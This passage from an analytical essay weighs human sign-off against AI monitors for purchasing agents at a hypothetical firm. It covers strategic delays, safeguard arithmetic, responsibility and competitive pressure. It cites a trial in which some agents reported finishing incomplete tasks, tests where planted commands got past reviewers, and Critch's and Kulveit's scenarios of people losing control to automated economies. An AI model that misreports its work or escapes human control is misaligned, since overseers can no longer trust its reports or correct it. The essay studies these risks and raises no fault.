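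Emre Kazim, co-founder of the AI governance company Holistic AI, argues for letting machines supervise machines in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026). He says people cannot follow systems that make millions of decisions, or read the record of an agent that took hundreds of steps. At best, human reviewers can explain a fast failure after the damage. He wants a separate AI system to watch the agent, while people define the thresholds, receive serious cases and answer for the results. Palmer, in *The red flag for AI?*, adds that the reviewer should be a genuinely different model. In his view, competence, authority and independence should be properties of the whole oversight system.

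Kazim's company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and he gives no detection rates. His position is also closer to that of Baum and colleagues than his article's title suggests, because people still set the rules. The open question is how far a machine may interpret those rules in unclear cases.

Burak Oktenli, who writes about military command, calls for "strategic latency", meaning deliberate delays in high-stakes processes to preserve time for human judgement. On this view, a company that can't review its agent's decisions in time has chosen to run the agent too fast. The Cipher Brief's opinion article partly agrees, saying that if reviewers can't really verify decisions, an organisation should either slow or narrow the system until they can, or admit that the decisions are autonomous and design its controls accordingly.

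A company can limit delays to the steps that are hard to undo. Wexmoor's agent, for example, could compare 40 motor makers overnight and then wait five working days before ending a contract.

### Situations nobody foresaw

Manheim and Homewood accept preset limits alone only for fully described systems. They add that advanced AI may pose some risks that nobody has thought to look for. They recommend both control and oversight for limited, well-understood systems, and warn against relying on either for many future autonomous systems.

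Baum and colleagues reply, in effect, that instructions don't have to be complete if people keep revising them. No list could be complete, because the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. A low price is normally a reason to buy, but an unusually low price from a manufacturer close to bankruptcy may be a reason not to. The purchasing manager can add that exception after she sees the first such order.

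Revising the limits works well for orders of bolts, where an early mistake does little harm and similar cases soon follow. It does not help if the first mistake closes the only foundry that can make a casting. A person approving that decision might notice the new circumstances, although the tests with planted commands showed that reviewers can miss even visible dangers.

Baum and colleagues cite two studies that also bear on whether agents can follow broad instructions. In the first, language models handled moral problems well when the description listed the relevant facts, but had difficulty picking those facts out of a mass of other material. A supplier's file looks more like that mass of material than a list of relevant facts. In the second, a trial of live agents under attack, some agents reported finishing tasks that were incomplete according to the system's records. A manager who inspects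 an agent's work should therefore check the stock and the supplier's confirmations as well as the agent's account.

### Stopping in time

Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure for comparing safeguards, which multiplies the share of cases that a safeguard covers, the share of errors it detects and the share of detected errors that someone can still put right. For Wexmoor it might look like this (all figures invented):

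| Safeguard | Covered | Detected | Put right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every order | 100% | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| Automated reviewer | 100% | 54% | 100% | 54% |
| Weekly comparison of stock with the production plan | 100% | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Five-day hold on changes of supplier | 2% | 60% | 100% | 1.2% |

The weekly comparison comes too late for most errors, but it still corrects more of them than sign-off does. This supports Kazim's view for everyday orders. It also shows why a late check can be worthwhile in purchasing, just as a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment it failed to block.

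The measure counts every error equally, which makes the five-day hold look almost useless. If supplier changes cause half of all losses from errors, and the hold prevents 60% of those losses, it prevents 30% of all losses from errors. The case for slowing a process therefore depends on a few decisions causing much of the loss.

### Who answers for the result

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how responsibility can disappear even when everyone means well. In their example, programmers know what a weapon can't do but assume that commanders will use it properly, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. A software vendor and a purchasing manager could be in the same position if the vendor knows that its agent ignores warranty terms and the manager believes that it checks them. The manager should find this out before using the agent, and the vendor should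 make that possible.

Baum and colleagues distinguish three common meanings of responsibility. Someone is *answerable* if others are entitled to demand her reasons, *blameworthy* if she was at fault, and *liable* if she must pay. Suppose Wexmoor's agent cuts its orders from a small supplier, which then has to lay off workers, although the purchasing manager took every reasonable precaution. In their view, the manager is answerable but not blameworthy.

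The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person cannot answer for harm she had no opportunity to consider. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against that type of harm. It seems fair to require her to explain those precautions, and this gives the supplier someone to ask. If the agent also failed to follow her instructions, its vendor would be fully answerable too. Their theory leaves open the separate question of who should pay the supplier.

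Their account covers one person directing one or more agents. It does not yet cover organisations as the responsible party, or agents negotiating with one another, which is a serious gap for supply chains.

Sign-off doesn't guarantee a fairer result. The Cipher Brief describes a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government systems while "digital escorts" in the United States entered their changes, often without understanding them. The escorts satisfied a rule about who could have access, but it would make little sense to hold them solely responsible for a harmful change. A planner who must approve more orders than she can read is in a similar position.

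*Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares giving authority to an agent with granting a power of attorney, which names a person, is in writing, sets limits and can be withdrawn. It claims that the control people give agents today has none of these features. That is too sweeping, because a company with a delegation-of-authority table has written limits that it can withdraw. But managers can't answer for agents they don't know about, and 82% of organisations in a survey conducted for a vendor of control tools had found agents running that nobody had approved. The paper itself calls the survey rough.

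### Competitive pressure to remove sign-off

A company might accept all the arguments for human approval and still abandon it because its competitors have. The Cipher Brief makes this argument about cybersecurity, with some evidence. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026. A defender who takes a week to approve a repair may now be too late. Palmer similarly claims that businesses in general will move ahead if they have lighter controls, but he supports this only with his comparison to the red-flag law.

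Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, took the argument much further in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his story, companies buy software that recommends business decisions, then let it manage their staff. Companies that automate less fall behind because the others negotiate faster and can handle more deals. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another. They form a "production web" that can operate without the rest of the economy, and people no longer understand what it is doing. No firm or machine planned this outcome, but by the time people realise that the web is using up things they need to live, such as farmland and drinking water, they depend on it too much to stop it.

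Another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, objected that the story depends on AI systems failing their own owners, since a system that served a shareholder well would warn her before helping to ruin her. His objection is strong against the ending but weaker against the earlier steps, because an owner who heeds the warning and slows down alone may lose business to the others.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even without a dramatic failure. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to consider people's interests, even if each replacement is sensible and no AI system seeks power. A planner who thinks an order will harm a local supplier can object, delay it or resign. If Wexmoor no longer needs planners,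 it can ignore her objection without disrupting its work.

One objection is that people would still own the firms and buy their products, though this is less reassuring for people who live on wages and own few shares. Another is that governments can require every firm to keep certain controls, as US regulators do with brokers, so that no firm gains by dropping them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments would also depend less on their citizens, but they are predicting what would happen in a much more automated world.

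Both works describe where incentives might lead, but neither measures how quickly firms are removing human approval. Capgemini's survey of executives showed little sign of a rush to remove it, but executives' opinions might change quickly if a large competitor succeeded without it.

### Speed when goods take weeks to arrive

Critch's story depends on fast decisions being a large advantage, and in supply chains they often aren't, because a rival that decides in seconds still has to wait for materials and construction. Suppose the foundry needs eight weeks to deliver castings, and a planner takes four hours to approve the order (the figures in this example and the next two are invented). Approval then adds 0.3% to the total time. If a new plant takes two years to build, a three-week board review adds about 3%.

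The cost of sign-off may create more pressure than the delay does. Reviewing every order would cost Wexmoor €1,500 a day, or 0.25% of its daily purchases. A rival that skipped those reviews would gain a small price advantage, which could matter where profit margins are thin. That advantage would be a reason to stop reviewing orders for bolts, but hardly one to let an agent choose where to build a plant.

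Speed does matter when companies compete for something scarce. If a storm leaves only one lorry on a route, the first company to book it gets it. Slow production can even make a fast decision more valuable. Suppose the foundry has one free production slot in the next three months. If a rival's agent takes it in ten seconds while Wexmoor's planner needs four hours to approve the order, Wexmoor has to wait three months for another slot.

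Wexmoor could respond by removing sign-off from all orders for castings. Less drastically, it could give the agent a general authorisation to reserve a slot for a small, refundable deposit, and still require sign-off on the order. But if every buyer did this, agents would reserve slots that nobody needed, and the foundry would have to raise its deposits.

The foundry could also collect requests until 4 p.m. and then allocate the slot by a published rule, so that an agent that applied in ten seconds would have no advantage over a planner who took four hours. Wexmoor can't impose such a rule on its suppliers, but a foundry might welcome one because it would have time to find out which orders were real.
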